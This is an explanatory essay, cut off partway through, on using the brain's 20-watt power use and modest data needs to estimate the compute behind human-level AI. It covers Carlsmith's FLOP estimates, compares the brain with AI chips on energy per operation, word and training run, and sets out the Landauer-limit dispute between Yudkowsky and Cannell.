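# The Human Brain's Energy and Data Efficiency as a Benchmark for AI Timelines

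## What a forecaster hopes to learn from the brain

The human brain is the only system so far with human-level general intelligence. It runs on about 20 watts, as much as a dim light bulb, and a person learns to speak, read and hold a job from far less text than AI companies use to train a large language model. In *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026) estimate that the difference in energy for a lifetime of learning is several orders of magnitude. Forecasters have used the brain's low power use and small data needs to estimate how much computation human-level AI needs, when it could arrive and how far it could improve after that.

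### Units and terms

Computer scientists count computation in floating point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a format like scientific notation. FLOP measures an amount of computation and FLOP/s (operations per second) measures its speed, though people call both "compute". Similarly, a joule is an amount of energy, and a watt is a rate of one joule per second. A brain running at a steady 20 watts uses about 1.7 million joules a day and about 11 billion joules, or about 3,200 kilowatt-hours, by the age of 18. Energy efficiency is the useful computation a system does per unit of energy, measured in FLOP per joule.

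FLOP/s measures only arithmetic speed. Joseph Carlsmith used it in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), but warned that memory and the speed of moving data matter just as much. In one of his examples, Eugene Izhikevich had to regenerate the anatomy of his simulated brain at every time step because he had no room to store its 10,000 terabytes of connection strengths. Carlsmith's figures assume a machine with enough memory and bandwidth to keep its arithmetic units busy, so they aren't enough to determine which actual computer could do a brain's work.

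An AI model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until the outputs improve. People often loosely compare a parameter to a synapse, a connection between two neurons whose strength changes with learning. Training takes far more computation than running the finished model, because it involves running the model repeatedly and correcting it. Carlsmith cites ResNet-152, an image classifier that takes about 10^10 FLOP to label one picture and took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, played 4.9 million games against itself in training. Language models train on text split into tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks (Frank, 2023). The training material for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, contained about 500 billion tokens.

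### From hardware dates to compute-based forecasts

The early brain-based forecasts considered only the computing power needed to run a mind. Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, compared the retina with robot vision programs, scaled the result up by size to 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second) for the whole brain, and expected cheap machines of that power in the 2020s. In Edge's *The Singularity*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected $1,000 of computing to match the brain's 20 million billion calculations per second in about twenty years. His 2005 book, as reconstructed in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), predicts that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029 and that a "singularity" will occur around 2045. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, instead estimated the computing power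 needed to simulate an actual brain at 10^18, 10^22 or 10^25 FLOP/s, depending on the level of biological detail. Their earliest dates for doing this on a $1 million machine range from 2019 to 2087, according to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*.

These writers knew that hardware alone does not produce a thinking machine. Kurzweil called it "necessary but not sufficient" and trusted brain science to deliver the software in time, though AI Impacts objects that he never expressed that progress in years or compared it with the pace of hardware. Machine learning makes the software problem a little more tractable for a forecaster, because training turns computation and data into programs that nobody knows how to write by hand. The amount of computation and data required is at least a partial measure of how hard the software is to get. Forecasters have therefore shifted their attention from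 the FLOP/s needed to run a brain-like system to the total FLOP needed to train one.

A compute-based forecast has three inputs: the training compute that the capability requires, the training compute available now, and the factor by which available compute grows each year. The wait in years is log(required ÷ available) ÷ log(yearly growth). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these trends, puts the largest known training run, that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 FLOP, and growth since 2020 at roughly five times a year. Suppose, for illustration, that human-level AI takes 10^30 FLOP. The shortfall is then a factor of 2,000, which fivefold yearly growth closes in a little under five years. Better algorithms shorten the wait by getting more out of each operation. Forecasters account for this with effective compute, which is the physical FLOP multiplied by the gain from better algorithms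 since a reference year. In Epoch AI's own forecasting model, investment and hardware prices determine the physical FLOP, and algorithmic progress converts it into effective FLOP. If algorithmic progress tripled the effective compute from each physical FLOP every year, effective compute would grow fifteenfold a year and the wait in the example would drop below three years.

Forecasters cannot look up the required compute, so they use the brain to estimate it, most famously in the biological "anchors" of Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra. The effect of an error in that estimate depends on how fast compute grows. If compute grows fivefold a year, a tenfold error shifts the forecast date by about 17 months, and even a thousandfold error shifts it by only a little over four years. If spending stopped rising and compute grew only because chips got cheaper, it would grow by 49% a year, Epoch AI's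 estimate of the gain in chip performance per dollar. A tenfold error would then shift the date by almost six years, and a thousandfold error by about 17.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, doubt that compute can keep growing at its recent rate through 2030. Chip sales give some reason to share their doubt. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the compute used in the largest training runs keeps growing fivefold a year, its share of that supply will roughly double annually, which cannot last.

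### Proof, estimate and ceiling

Forecasters take three different things from the brain and often run them together.

The most modest lesson is that human-level intelligence can run on 20 watts, because the brain does. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company SSI, made a parallel argument about learning in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He said that the robustness of human learning is "a proof that it can be done". The argument assumes that a machine could in principle do anything the brain does, which Carlsmith grants at the outset. Most readers will probably grant it too, but the brain shows only that some arrangement of matter does the job on 20 watts. That arrangement may be nothing like a chip that anyone knows how to make, so the argument doesn't give a date. Sutskever also cautioned that neurons may do more computing than people think. If they do, estimates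 of the brain's computation in FLOP/s would have to rise, because they are inferred, but the 20-watt figure would stand because it is measured.

Using the brain to estimate what AI will need requires considerably more assumptions. The forecaster has to assume that someone can convert the activity of neurons into FLOP, that engineers will end up with a design neither much better nor much worse than evolution's, and that the compute needed to run a system is some guide to the compute needed to train it. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith's summary of his study, compares the problem to building a bridge. Suppose you want to know whether you have enough bricks, and there is already one bridge across the river. If it is made of brick, you can count the bricks and learn that, say, 100,000 are enough, though fewer might do. If it is made of steel, the number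 of bricks "equivalent" to it has no definite meaning until you specify what you want to know. For that reason, Carlsmith avoids claiming that any number of FLOP/s is the brain's equivalent. His headline figure, 10^15 FLOP/s, is an amount he thinks is more likely than not enough, given the right software.

Forecasters can easily overlook the condition that developers have the right software. The first program that works might need far more resources than a brain uses because its developers will lack that software, though the best possible program might need far fewer. A brain-based estimate can therefore be too high or too low, even if the neuroscience behind it is sound.

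The boldest of the three claims is that the brain is a ceiling, and that AI will never get much more than a brain does out of a joule or a page of text. This assumes that the brain is close to the best that any design could achieve, including designs nobody has thought of. One example cannot establish that, so the support has to come from physics or the theory of learning. Carlsmith lists reasons to expect that the brain could be more efficient. Evolution had to fit it into a limited volume, feed it, grow it from a small genome and build it from slow, unreliable parts, and could never start again. Carlsmith also records the contrary expectation, that biological information-processing will turn out to be extremely efficient, or ill-suited to copying on digital hardware.

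Even a true ceiling of this kind would limit only what AI can do with each unit of energy or data. The largest AI data centres are approaching a gigawatt, according to Epoch AI, and a gigawatt could power 50 million brains. Someone who thinks no machine can do more per joule than the brain still has to explain why a machine with that much more energy should stop at the human level.

### Four kinds of efficiency

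"The brain is more efficient than AI" can mean at least four things.

- Energy per operation: the joules a system spends on one elementary step of computation. Its inverse is energy efficiency.
- Operations per task: the number of steps the system takes to get a job done. Better algorithms bring it down. OpenAI has measured this for training, as the fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed capability, and Epoch AI's *AI software progress* tracks much the same thing under the name of algorithmic progress.
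- Data per skill, or data efficiency: how much text, practice or other experience a learner needs to reach a given level.
- Distance from the best possible: how far a system's use of energy, operations or data lies above the least that physics or mathematics allows.

The energy a task uses, and therefore its electricity cost, is the energy per operation multiplied by the number of operations. A system can do very well on one factor and very badly on the other. Moravec estimates that the brain performs the equivalent of 10^14 instructions per second, which at 20 watts is a very efficient five trillion instructions per joule. A person who spends a minute on a long multiplication therefore uses 1,200 joules and the equivalent of 6×10^15 instructions. Yet Moravec rates a person's general-purpose calculating ability at under a millionth of a MIPS, or less than one instruction per second, so the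 minute yields fewer than 60 useful steps of arithmetic. A pocket calculator does the same multiplication almost instantly on the current from a small solar cell.

Moravec's explanation, in *Rise of the Robots* (1999), is that people handle digits as complicated shapes, using hundreds of billions of neurons for minutes to do work that a few hundred neurons, rewired for the purpose, could do in milliseconds. Toyoizumi and colleagues point out that the brain's energy use is remarkably stable across different kinds of activity, so it saves little energy on an easy task. The comparison is unfair to the brain, which evolved for other work and would do much better at recognising a face. During that one minute, the same brain could be close to the physical limit in energy per operation and still use some 14 orders of magnitude more operations than the task requires. We therefore can't say how close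 the brain is to the best possible without specifying the task and the resource.

Large language models use far more data per skill than people do. Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Patel argues that training them can still make economic sense because the developer trains a model once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. Moravec anticipated this advantage in 1998, when he wrote that each customer's copy of a speech-recognition program is "born" fully educated. Human experts can't copy their education to others, so each new one has to start from the beginning.

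Measurements of the brain's energy and data use are consistent with two views. The brain may be near the best possible design, leaving engineers little to gain, or it may be far from the best and just happen to be the first design that worked. Measuring the brain's power use or counting the words a person learns from can't settle the question, because neither shows how efficient other designs could be. A forecaster can consistently hold one view about energy and the other about data. The two views lead people to different dates for human-level AI and different limits on what AI can achieve.

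## Converting the brain's 20 watts into computation and comparing it with AI chips

### Where the 20 watts go

An adult's brain makes up about 2% of body weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025). An adult who eats about 2,000 kilocalories a day uses an average of roughly 100 watts, so the brain uses about 20 watts. In infants, the brain's share of the body's energy is closer to half. Brain cells burn glucose with oxygen from the blood to make ATP, the molecule that powers almost everything else they do. The 20 watts therefore includes the energy used to keep the cells alive as well as the energy used for thinking.

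Only a small part of the brain's 20 watts goes to anything like computing. Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, separated the energy that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, uses for computation from the energy it uses for electrical pulses and other parts of sending signals between neurons. According to *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, a preprint of the same work, computation takes 0.1 watts and long-distance communication takes 3.5. Their first version, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (2020), put computation at 0.2 watts and communication at a little over 20 times as much, so the split evidently depends on how one counts the energy. The other 16 watts or so go to the rest of the brain, to the upkeep of cells, and to losses when cells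 turn glucose into ATP.

A fair comparison uses the brain's full 20 watts and all the power a chip draws, because chips, like the brain, spend most of their energy moving data. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites figures of about 20 femtojoules (20 million-billionths of a joule) to add two 32-bit numbers and 1.3 nanojoules to fetch them from memory, roughly 64,000 times as much. A chip's power rating includes the energy spent moving data. Dividing the brain's computation by 0.1 watts instead of 20 would exclude that energy for the brain only, making the brain look 200 times as efficient.

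### Four ways to count the brain's operations

The brain's computation can't be inferred from its power use alone, since even two chips that draw the same power can differ tenfold in speed if one is old and the other new. Converting watts to FLOP per joule requires counting operations, and there is no agreed unit to count in the brain. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough to do the brain's work.

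Carlsmith puts most weight on the "mechanistic" method, which adds up the cost of modelling the brain's signals. Neurons signal with spikes, which are brief electrical pulses that travel to other neurons through synapses. The main calculation multiplies three numbers:

- 10^14 to 10^15 synapses;
- 0.1 to 1 spikes arriving at each synapse per second;
- 1 to 100 FLOP to model the effect of each arrival.

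The product runs from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. One FLOP per spike could be enough because, on the simplest model, an arriving spike adds the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage, which is a single addition. The upper figure of 100 allows for complications, such as a spike's effect rising and fading over about 20 milliseconds. Rahul Sarpeshkar, one of the researchers whose estimates Carlsmith reviews, allows 40 FLOP for this rise and fall.

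The brain's energy supply limits the firing rate used in this calculation, because spikes take a lot of energy. Carlsmith relies on Peter Lennie's estimate, based on energy use, that neurons in the cortex fire only 0.16 times a second on average, and that an average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Many earlier estimates ignored this limit. Kurzweil got his 20 million billion calculations per second by multiplying 100 trillion connections by 200 calculations per second each. At Carlsmith's highest firing rate of one spike per second, and one calculation per spike, the same number of connections would give 10^14 calculations per second, 200 times fewer.

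Besides the synapses, a model of the brain has to compute whether each neuron fires. Carlsmith allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for this, which for about 10^11 neurons again gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. A common simplified model of a neuron needs 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s. The top of the range is enough for the Hodgkin-Huxley model, a set of equations for the currents through the cell's membrane, which he expects many computational neuroscientists to consider more detailed than necessary. He guesses that learning fits within the same range, partly because many of the changes involved are slow, and that the brain's other signals (hormone-like chemicals, electric fields, the activity of non-neuronal cells) add little because they are slower, rarer or less precise.

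The "functional" method starts from a part of the brain that a computer can already imitate and scales up. Moravec estimated that imitating the retina takes 10^9 calculations per second. The whole brain is 10^3 to 10^6 times the retina, depending on whether one scales by mass, neurons, synapses or energy use, so his figure implies 10^12 to 10^15 for the brain. But Moravec assumed that the retina only detects edges and motion, and it also does things such as anticipating movement and adapting to changes in lighting. Neural networks that predict the retina's output need around 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, which scales up to between 10^16 and 10^20. Carlsmith takes this as weak evidence that his mechanistic range is too low, though the networks may well use far more computation than the task requires.

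Carlsmith also makes an estimate based on the visual cortex. EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier, uses about 10^9 FLOP per picture, and a person can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching that rate would take 10^10 FLOP/s. In his middle case, he supposes that a human-level classifier would need 100 times as much, or 10^12 FLOP/s, and that the brain does this work with 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the whole brain. The whole brain would then need 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. His low and high cases range from 10^13 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s. He calls the two adjustment factors "very made-up", so the result's agreement with the mechanistic range is weak evidence.

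Carlsmith gives the other two methods less attention. One calculates how many FLOP/s an ideal computer could do on 20 watts without breaking the Landauer limit, the physical minimum energy for erasing a bit of information. The result is about 10^21 for 8-bit numbers. The other compares how fast the brain and computers move information around. AI Impacts estimated the brain's communication capacity and multiplied it by the ratio of computation to communication in eight supercomputers, which gave 10^16 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s. Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisors, compared the brain's communication with that of a single V100, a chip that cost about $10,000 at the time, and judged the brain's to be similar or worse. That would suggest 10^14 FLOP/s or less. Carlsmith didn't vet either of these communication estimates.

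After weighing all four methods, Carlsmith settles on his central figure of 10^15 FLOP/s and gives less than a 10% chance that the task needs more than 10^21. These are a philosopher's judgements, made after talking to many scientists, and he warns that those who agreed to talk may have leaned towards low numbers. The many earlier estimates provide little independent support, because most of them multiply synapses by firing rates and would share any error in that approach.

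### Should the number be higher or lower?

The most worrying evidence that Carlsmith's central estimate is too low comes from single neurons. David Beniaguev and colleagues, in a paper released in 2020 and published in 2021, trained an artificial neural network to predict the output of a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron, and needed seven layers to do it. Carlsmith calculates that the network in the 2020 version uses about 2×10^10 FLOP/s. If each of the brain's 10^11 neurons needs as much, the total is 2×10^21 FLOP/s, two million times his central estimate. The complexity seems to come from one type of receptor, NMDA. When the researchers removed its currents from the simulation, a much smaller network with one hidden layer was enough.

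Beniaguev and colleagues themselves think a smaller network could probably make the same predictions. They also tried to match the neuron's voltage and the timing of its spikes to the millisecond, which may be more precision than the brain needs. More fundamentally, the computation needed to predict something doesn't measure the useful computation it does. Predicting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, but that doesn't mean a hurricane can be used as a supercomputer. To get around this objection, Beniaguev and colleagues suggested trying to teach a real neuron a task that normally takes a network like theirs, such as recognising handwritten digits. If the neuron could learn this, Carlsmith says, that would be very strong evidence for the high estimates. Christiano is very sceptical that it could.

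Another reply concerns dendrites, the branches that receive a neuron's inputs and can process signals locally before passing them on. Dario Amodei, then another of Open Philanthropy's technical advisors, argued that this branching can't add much computation. In Carlsmith's toy example, a simple neuron adds up 1,000 inputs and then applies one nonlinear step that takes 10 FLOP, for a total of 1,010 FLOP. Giving it ten branches that each add 100 inputs and apply their own nonlinear step raises the total only to 1,120. A tree can't have more branches than inputs, so even the most elaborate version needs only about 11 times as much computation as the simple neuron. The argument is weaker if a model has to recompute every branch each millisecond, whether or not a spike has arrived, because a few hundred branches could then raise the compute budget a hundredfold or more.

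One reason for a low estimate is that much of the biology may not matter for what the brain accomplishes. A group of about 30 neurons in the stomachs of crabs and their relatives produces the rhythms that move the stomach muscles. Simulations with very different synapse strengths and cell properties produce nearly the same rhythm, so a copy of the circuit wouldn't have to get every detail right. But Eve Marder, an expert on this circuit, points out that its biological details also help it switch smoothly between rhythms, which most models can't do. In locusts, a neuron that helps the insect dodge approaching objects seems to use its complex biophysics to compute logarithms and multiply, which a program could do directly.

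In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes treats the brain's computation as a good upper bound on what a human-level, human-speed machine would need, and adjusts Carlsmith's mechanistic estimate modestly downwards. He also cites Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that such a machine would need very little computation, and a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus that it would need orders of magnitude more than Byrnes estimates.

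Some neuroscientists object to measuring the brain's efficiency in watts per FLOP. In *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026) say that nobody may know this figure until researchers establish a biological equivalent of the FLOP, a "BioFlop", and that the brain's analog nature may make this hard to determine. The term comes from a 2023 paper by Klaus Stiefel and Jay Coggan, who estimated that mimicking the human brain on computers would take orders of magnitude more energy than the United States produces in a year. They based this on the energy use of the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in realistic biological detail.

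The unit objection barely weakens Carlsmith's estimate, because he claimed only that a computer performing 10^15 FLOP/s with the right software could probably match the brain, not that the brain itself performs 10^15 FLOP/s. Stiefel and Coggan estimate the energy needed to simulate the brain's biology in detail. A forecaster who expects AI developers to train neural networks rather than simulate cells has no reason to include that energy in a forecast.

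Experiments haven't settled the matter even for the roundworm *C. elegans*, a far easier case. It has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but nobody has built a simulation that behaves like the worm across a wide range of situations. Researchers can't yet measure well enough what each cell does with its inputs, and Carlsmith doesn't think a lack of computing power is the main obstacle. Until researchers can make those measurements for human neurons, the range from 10^13 to 10^17 will probably stay about as wide as it is.

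### The brain against a chip

Dividing Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15 FLOP/s by 20 watts gives 5×10^13 FLOP per joule. This is how many operations a computer would need to perform to replace what the brain does with one joule.

The comparison with a chip depends on numerical precision, because chips calculate faster with numbers that use fewer bits. Carlsmith guesses that 8 bits would be adequate for modelling synapses, since studies suggest a synapse stores around 5 bits or fewer. Nvidia's B200, a widely used AI chip, has a rated peak of about 4.5×10^15 FLOP/s at 8-bit precision and draws up to 1,000 watts, or about 4.5×10^12 FLOP per joule.

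| FLOP/s assumed to match the brain | FLOP per joule at 20 watts | Compared with a B200 at 8-bit precision |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 5×10^11 | The chip does 9 times as much per joule |
| 10^15 | 5×10^13 | The brain does 11 times as much |
| 10^17 | 5×10^15 | The brain does 1,100 times as much |

The brain may therefore be a thousand times more energy-efficient than the chip, or it may have no advantage. At 16-bit precision the chip runs at half the speed, which doubles the brain's relative efficiency, but this change is small compared with the 10,000-fold range. Chips also fall well short of their rated peak on real workloads, often by a factor of two or three.

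*More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion with slightly different inputs. It counts one operation each time a spike reaches a synapse and assumes neurons fire 0.7 times per second, which gives the brain 3.5 to 35 trillion operations per joule. Most of the 170 AI chips in the survey it uses fall below the lower figure, but some that work with 4-bit or 8-bit numbers approach or exceed it. Olin-Ammentorp expects the remaining gap could close within the next decade.

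Chips are much further behind in memory. Olin-Ammentorp calculates that the brain holds between 59 and 590 terabytes if each synapse stores 4.7 bits, while the largest chip in the survey holds 288 gigabytes. Storing the lower amount would take about 200 such chips. At a kilowatt each, they would draw 200 kilowatts, or 10,000 times the brain's power, even though a fraction of one chip could supply the 10^15 FLOP/s. If a machine needs a parameter for every synapse, memory is a bigger obstacle than the power needed for arithmetic.

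Carlsmith's figure can also be used to estimate the total computation of a human upbringing. Over a billion seconds, or about 32 years, a brain that matches 10^15 FLOP/s does the equivalent of 10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 FLOP. Counting only to age 18 would give a little over half as much, which is a negligible difference at this level of precision. Given the range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, the lifetime figure could be anywhere from 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP. Forecasters have used the lifetime figure as an estimate of the training compute for human-level AI (the "lifetime anchor").

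### Energy per word and per task

Brains and AI chips can also be compared without FLOP, by the energy they use per word, which is closer to the work people pay for. People speak at a median rate of about 200 words per minute. A 20-watt brain uses 1,200 joules in a minute, so Olin-Ammentorp calculates that a speaker's brain uses about 6 joules per word. He compared this with published measurements of 12 language models running on Nvidia's data-centre chips and found that the models use distinctly less energy per word than people do. He assumed two tokens per word, more than English text usually needs, so his estimate of the models' energy use is, if anything, too high.

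The 6 joules also cover what a speaker's brain does besides language, such as watching the room and keeping the body upright, so one could argue that only part of that energy should count. Olin-Ammentorp replies that all of it should count because a person can't switch those other processes off. That seems right for measuring how much energy a person needs to do the work, but the total is a poor measure of how efficiently the brain handles language itself.

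The models' advantage depends on serving many users at once. For each token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, and this takes the same energy whether it is working on one request or fifty, so operators process requests in batches. In Olin-Ammentorp's formula, the energy per token is m + k/b, where k is the fixed energy needed to load the parameters, b is the number of requests in the batch, and m is the energy each request adds. As the batch grows, k/b shrinks towards zero, but users wait longer for each token.

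By a rough calculation, a small model serving a single user needs only slightly less energy per word than a human speaker. A model with 10 billion parameters fills 10 gigabytes at 8 bits each. The H100, the chip generation before the B200, can read 3.3 terabytes per second from memory, so one pass over the parameters takes 3 milliseconds. At the chip's maximum of about 700 watts, that comes to 2 joules per token, or 4 joules per word on Olin-Ammentorp's conversion. A model ten times the size would use several times more energy than the speaker. The brain needs no batching, so its advantage could well return in a household robot that has to run its own model on one situation at a time.

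Machines have a larger energy advantage in writing than in speech, because people write much more slowly than they talk. Suppose someone takes an hour to write a 300-word page. Their brain uses 72,000 joules and their whole body uses 360,000. At 6 joules per word, a model would use 1,800 joules, and the models in the benchmark use less. The model could produce 40 times as much text, including drafts and hidden reasoning, before it used as much energy as the writer's brain. This assumes the model's page is as good as the person's. If someone has to spend ten minutes checking it, their brain uses another 12,000 joules, which is more than the model used to write it.

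### Energy for learning

The brain's energy advantage is clearest in learning. At 20 watts, a brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours in 20 years. Olin-Ammentorp counts the whole body, arguing that people use all of it to gather experience, and at 100 watts the total is five times as large. Even so, he finds that 25 years of human life takes about as much energy as training a 10-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards.

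Epoch AI puts the training compute of Grok 4, a frontier model, at 5×10^26 FLOP. The energy estimate here assumes that the data centre delivered 5×10^11 useful FLOP per joule, about a third of the H100's rated efficiency at 16-bit precision, to allow for idle time, networking and cooling. At that efficiency, the training run used 10^15 joules, or about 280 million kilowatt-hours. That is 80,000 times what a brain uses in 20 years.

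The factor of 80,000 has two parts. On Carlsmith's central estimate, a brain performs about 6×10^23 FLOP in 20 years, so Grok 4's training took about 800 times as many operations, and each operation used about 100 times as much energy. Better chips could reduce only the energy per operation. The number of operations depends on how the model learns and how much data it needs. This split changes with the estimate of the brain's computation. If the brain matches only 10^13 FLOP/s, the chips used no more energy per operation than the brain did, and the whole gap comes from the number of operations.

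If 100 million people use the model, the training energy comes to 2.8 kilowatt-hours per user, about as much as a brain uses in six days. This calculation leaves out failed experiments and earlier versions of the model, which could multiply the training energy several times. On the brain's side, it leaves out the teachers' energy and the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that produced the brain.

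### Can the cost of energy delay AI?

Suppose an AI chip and its share of the server and network cost $40,000 and last four years, or $10,000 a year. Suppose also that the chip draws 1.5 kilowatts around the clock, including cooling and supporting equipment, and that electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The chip then uses about 13,000 kilowatt-hours a year, which cost about $1,050, a little under a tenth of the total annual cost. If the price of electricity doubled, its share would still be only about 17%.

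This limits how much the brain's energy efficiency can matter to a forecast. Even if electricity were free, the same budget would buy only about 10% more computation. At the recent fivefold yearly growth in training compute, a 10% gain brings a forecast forward by about three weeks. If growth came only from cheaper chips, at 49% a year, the same gain would bring it forward by about three months. A forecaster who argues that AI will take decades longer because chips use so much more energy than the brain has to explain how electricity, a tenth of the cost, could cause such a delay.

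In replies to comments on his essay *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell imagines 1,000 chips running 1,000 copies of a brain-sized network. Each copy would draw a kilowatt, 50 times what a brain uses, but Cannell doesn't think this matters much, because human workers cost four or five orders of magnitude more than the energy they run on. That estimate looks a little high. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a brain's yearly energy would cost $14, and a salary of $50,000 is about 3,600 times that. But his point still holds. Drawing a kilowatt all year would cost $700, so a machine that could do the job would be cheap to power even if it used many times more energy than Cannell supposes.

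The shortage of grid power for data centres is a separate problem, more about how much electricity a site can get, and when, than about the price of each kilowatt-hour. A gigawatt would run about 670,000 of the chips in the example, but a developer that wants that much power in one place may have to wait years for power stations, transmission lines and permits. Until the power arrives, the chips sit idle and each loses $10,000 of its value per year, nearly ten times what its electricity would have cost. Developers therefore have good reason to pay well above the usual price for power they can have sooner.

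Energy efficiency matters much more when power is limited. A site with a fixed supply of power can double its computation only if its chips do twice as much per joule. If power limited the largest training runs, AI forecast to need ten times more compute would have to wait for new power supplies, more efficient chips, or algorithms that need fewer operations. On Carlsmith's central estimate, the brain is about eleven times as energy-efficient as the B200. That gap would then be a rough guide to how much more efficient chips are known to be able to become, but only if the estimate is about right.

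## Checking how close the brain is to physical limits

How far chips could surpass the brain's energy efficiency depends on how close the brain already is to the physical limit on computation per joule. If it is near that limit, chips will be able to improve only slightly after matching it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Jacob Cannell, who both write about AI, have published estimates of this gap that differ by about five orders of magnitude.

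### The Landauer limit

The limit takes its name from the physicist Rolf Landauer, who derived it in 1961. Erasing one bit costs at least kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38×10^-23 joules per kelvin), T is the absolute temperature and ln 2 is about 0.693. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this comes to

1.38×10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3×10^-21 joules per bit.

Physicists often write this as about 0.02 electronvolts (eV), a unit suited to single electrons.

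The minimum energy needed to erase a bit follows from the second law of thermodynamics. Before the erasure the bit could be 0 or 1, and afterwards it is always 0, so the computer has half as many possible states. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much entropy as the computer loses, and they gain it as heat. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020), an interview Carlsmith conducted for his study, Riedel describes temperature as the exchange rate between energy and entropy.

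At this energy per erasure, 20 watts would allow about 7×10^21 erasures per second, which Carlsmith rounds to 10^22. One erasure is not equivalent to one FLOP, because a FLOP operates on numbers made of several bits. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), from the research group Forethought, counts ten erasures for an operation on 8-bit numbers. The operation turns two numbers into one, which erases 8 bits, and the intermediate steps erase a few more. At ten erasures per FLOP, the brain could perform at most 7×10^20 FLOP/s, close to Carlsmith's ceiling of 10^21.

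This ceiling would fail if the brain could do a great deal of useful work without erasing information. Riedel thinks it can't. When a rock flies at your head, trillions of photons bounce off it towards your eyes, and the brain has to reduce this to a decision to dodge left or right, which means throwing most of the information away. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan, January 23, 2020* (2020), Jared Kaplan, then a physicist at Johns Hopkins University, likewise expects roughly one erasure per operation. He is almost certain that the brain's real computation is many orders of magnitude below the ceiling. He compares the calculation to using the world's population as an upper bound on the number of fraudulent votes in an American election.

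### Yudkowsky's half a million

In late 2021, Yudkowsky estimated that the brain falls short of the thermodynamic limit by a factor of about half a million, in a passage that Cannell quotes in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023). He argued that a spike travels because ions flow through the neuron's membrane, and the neuron then has to pump thousands of them back across each stretch of its branches before it can fire again. By contrast, he said, ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the cell's fuel, may be close to 100% efficient, but it has had 1.5 billion years to evolve. He concluded that a machine could in principle compute far more efficiently than a brain.

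A rough check using Carlsmith's figures gives a similar number. At ten erasures per FLOP, the Landauer limit at body temperature is about 3.4×10^19 FLOP per joule, which is nearly 700,000 times the brain's 5×10^13. This factor is as uncertain as the estimate of the brain's computation. It falls to about 7,000 if the brain does the equivalent of 10^17 FLOP/s, and rises to about 70 million if it does the equivalent of 10^13.

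The physicists Carlsmith interviewed in 2020 also expected a large gap. Riedel points to the nerves that tell your leg to kick, which use far more energy than the limit requires for the few bits they carry. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020), David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute says protein synthesis in ribosomes comes within about two orders of magnitude of the limit. He expects neurons to be much less efficient, because they use very complicated machinery to send one bit down an axon (a neuron's output fibre), though he says he doesn't know. He also thinks a rigorous version of Carlsmith's calculation would take a large research project, because the formula applies to a simple erasure, whereas the brain constantly takes in new information while it computes.

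None of this shows whether a practical system could do better than the brain. Wolpert presumes that evolution has heavily optimised the brain for energy efficiency, because it uses so much of the body's energy.

### Cannell's case for an efficient brain

In *Brain Efficiency* (2022), Cannell came to almost the opposite conclusion from Yudkowsky. He argues that a working computer must use far more energy than the Landauer limit at every step, and that by this stricter standard the brain has little room to improve. The essay got little technical scrutiny until April 2023, when Cannell used it to argue against Yudkowsky. A pseudonymous writer, DaemonicSigil, replied with *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023). Two days later, an admirer of the essay offered money to anyone who would examine its physics in depth, in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain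 Efficiency* (2023).

Cannell starts with reliability, because heat in any computer can flip a bit held in place by very little energy. At 0.02 eV, roughly the bare Landauer limit, he estimates that a switch has a 49% chance of error, which makes it useless. The chance falls to 1% at 0.1 eV, and errors are very rare at 1 eV. He therefore assumes that a reliable bit needs about 1 eV, 50 times that limit.

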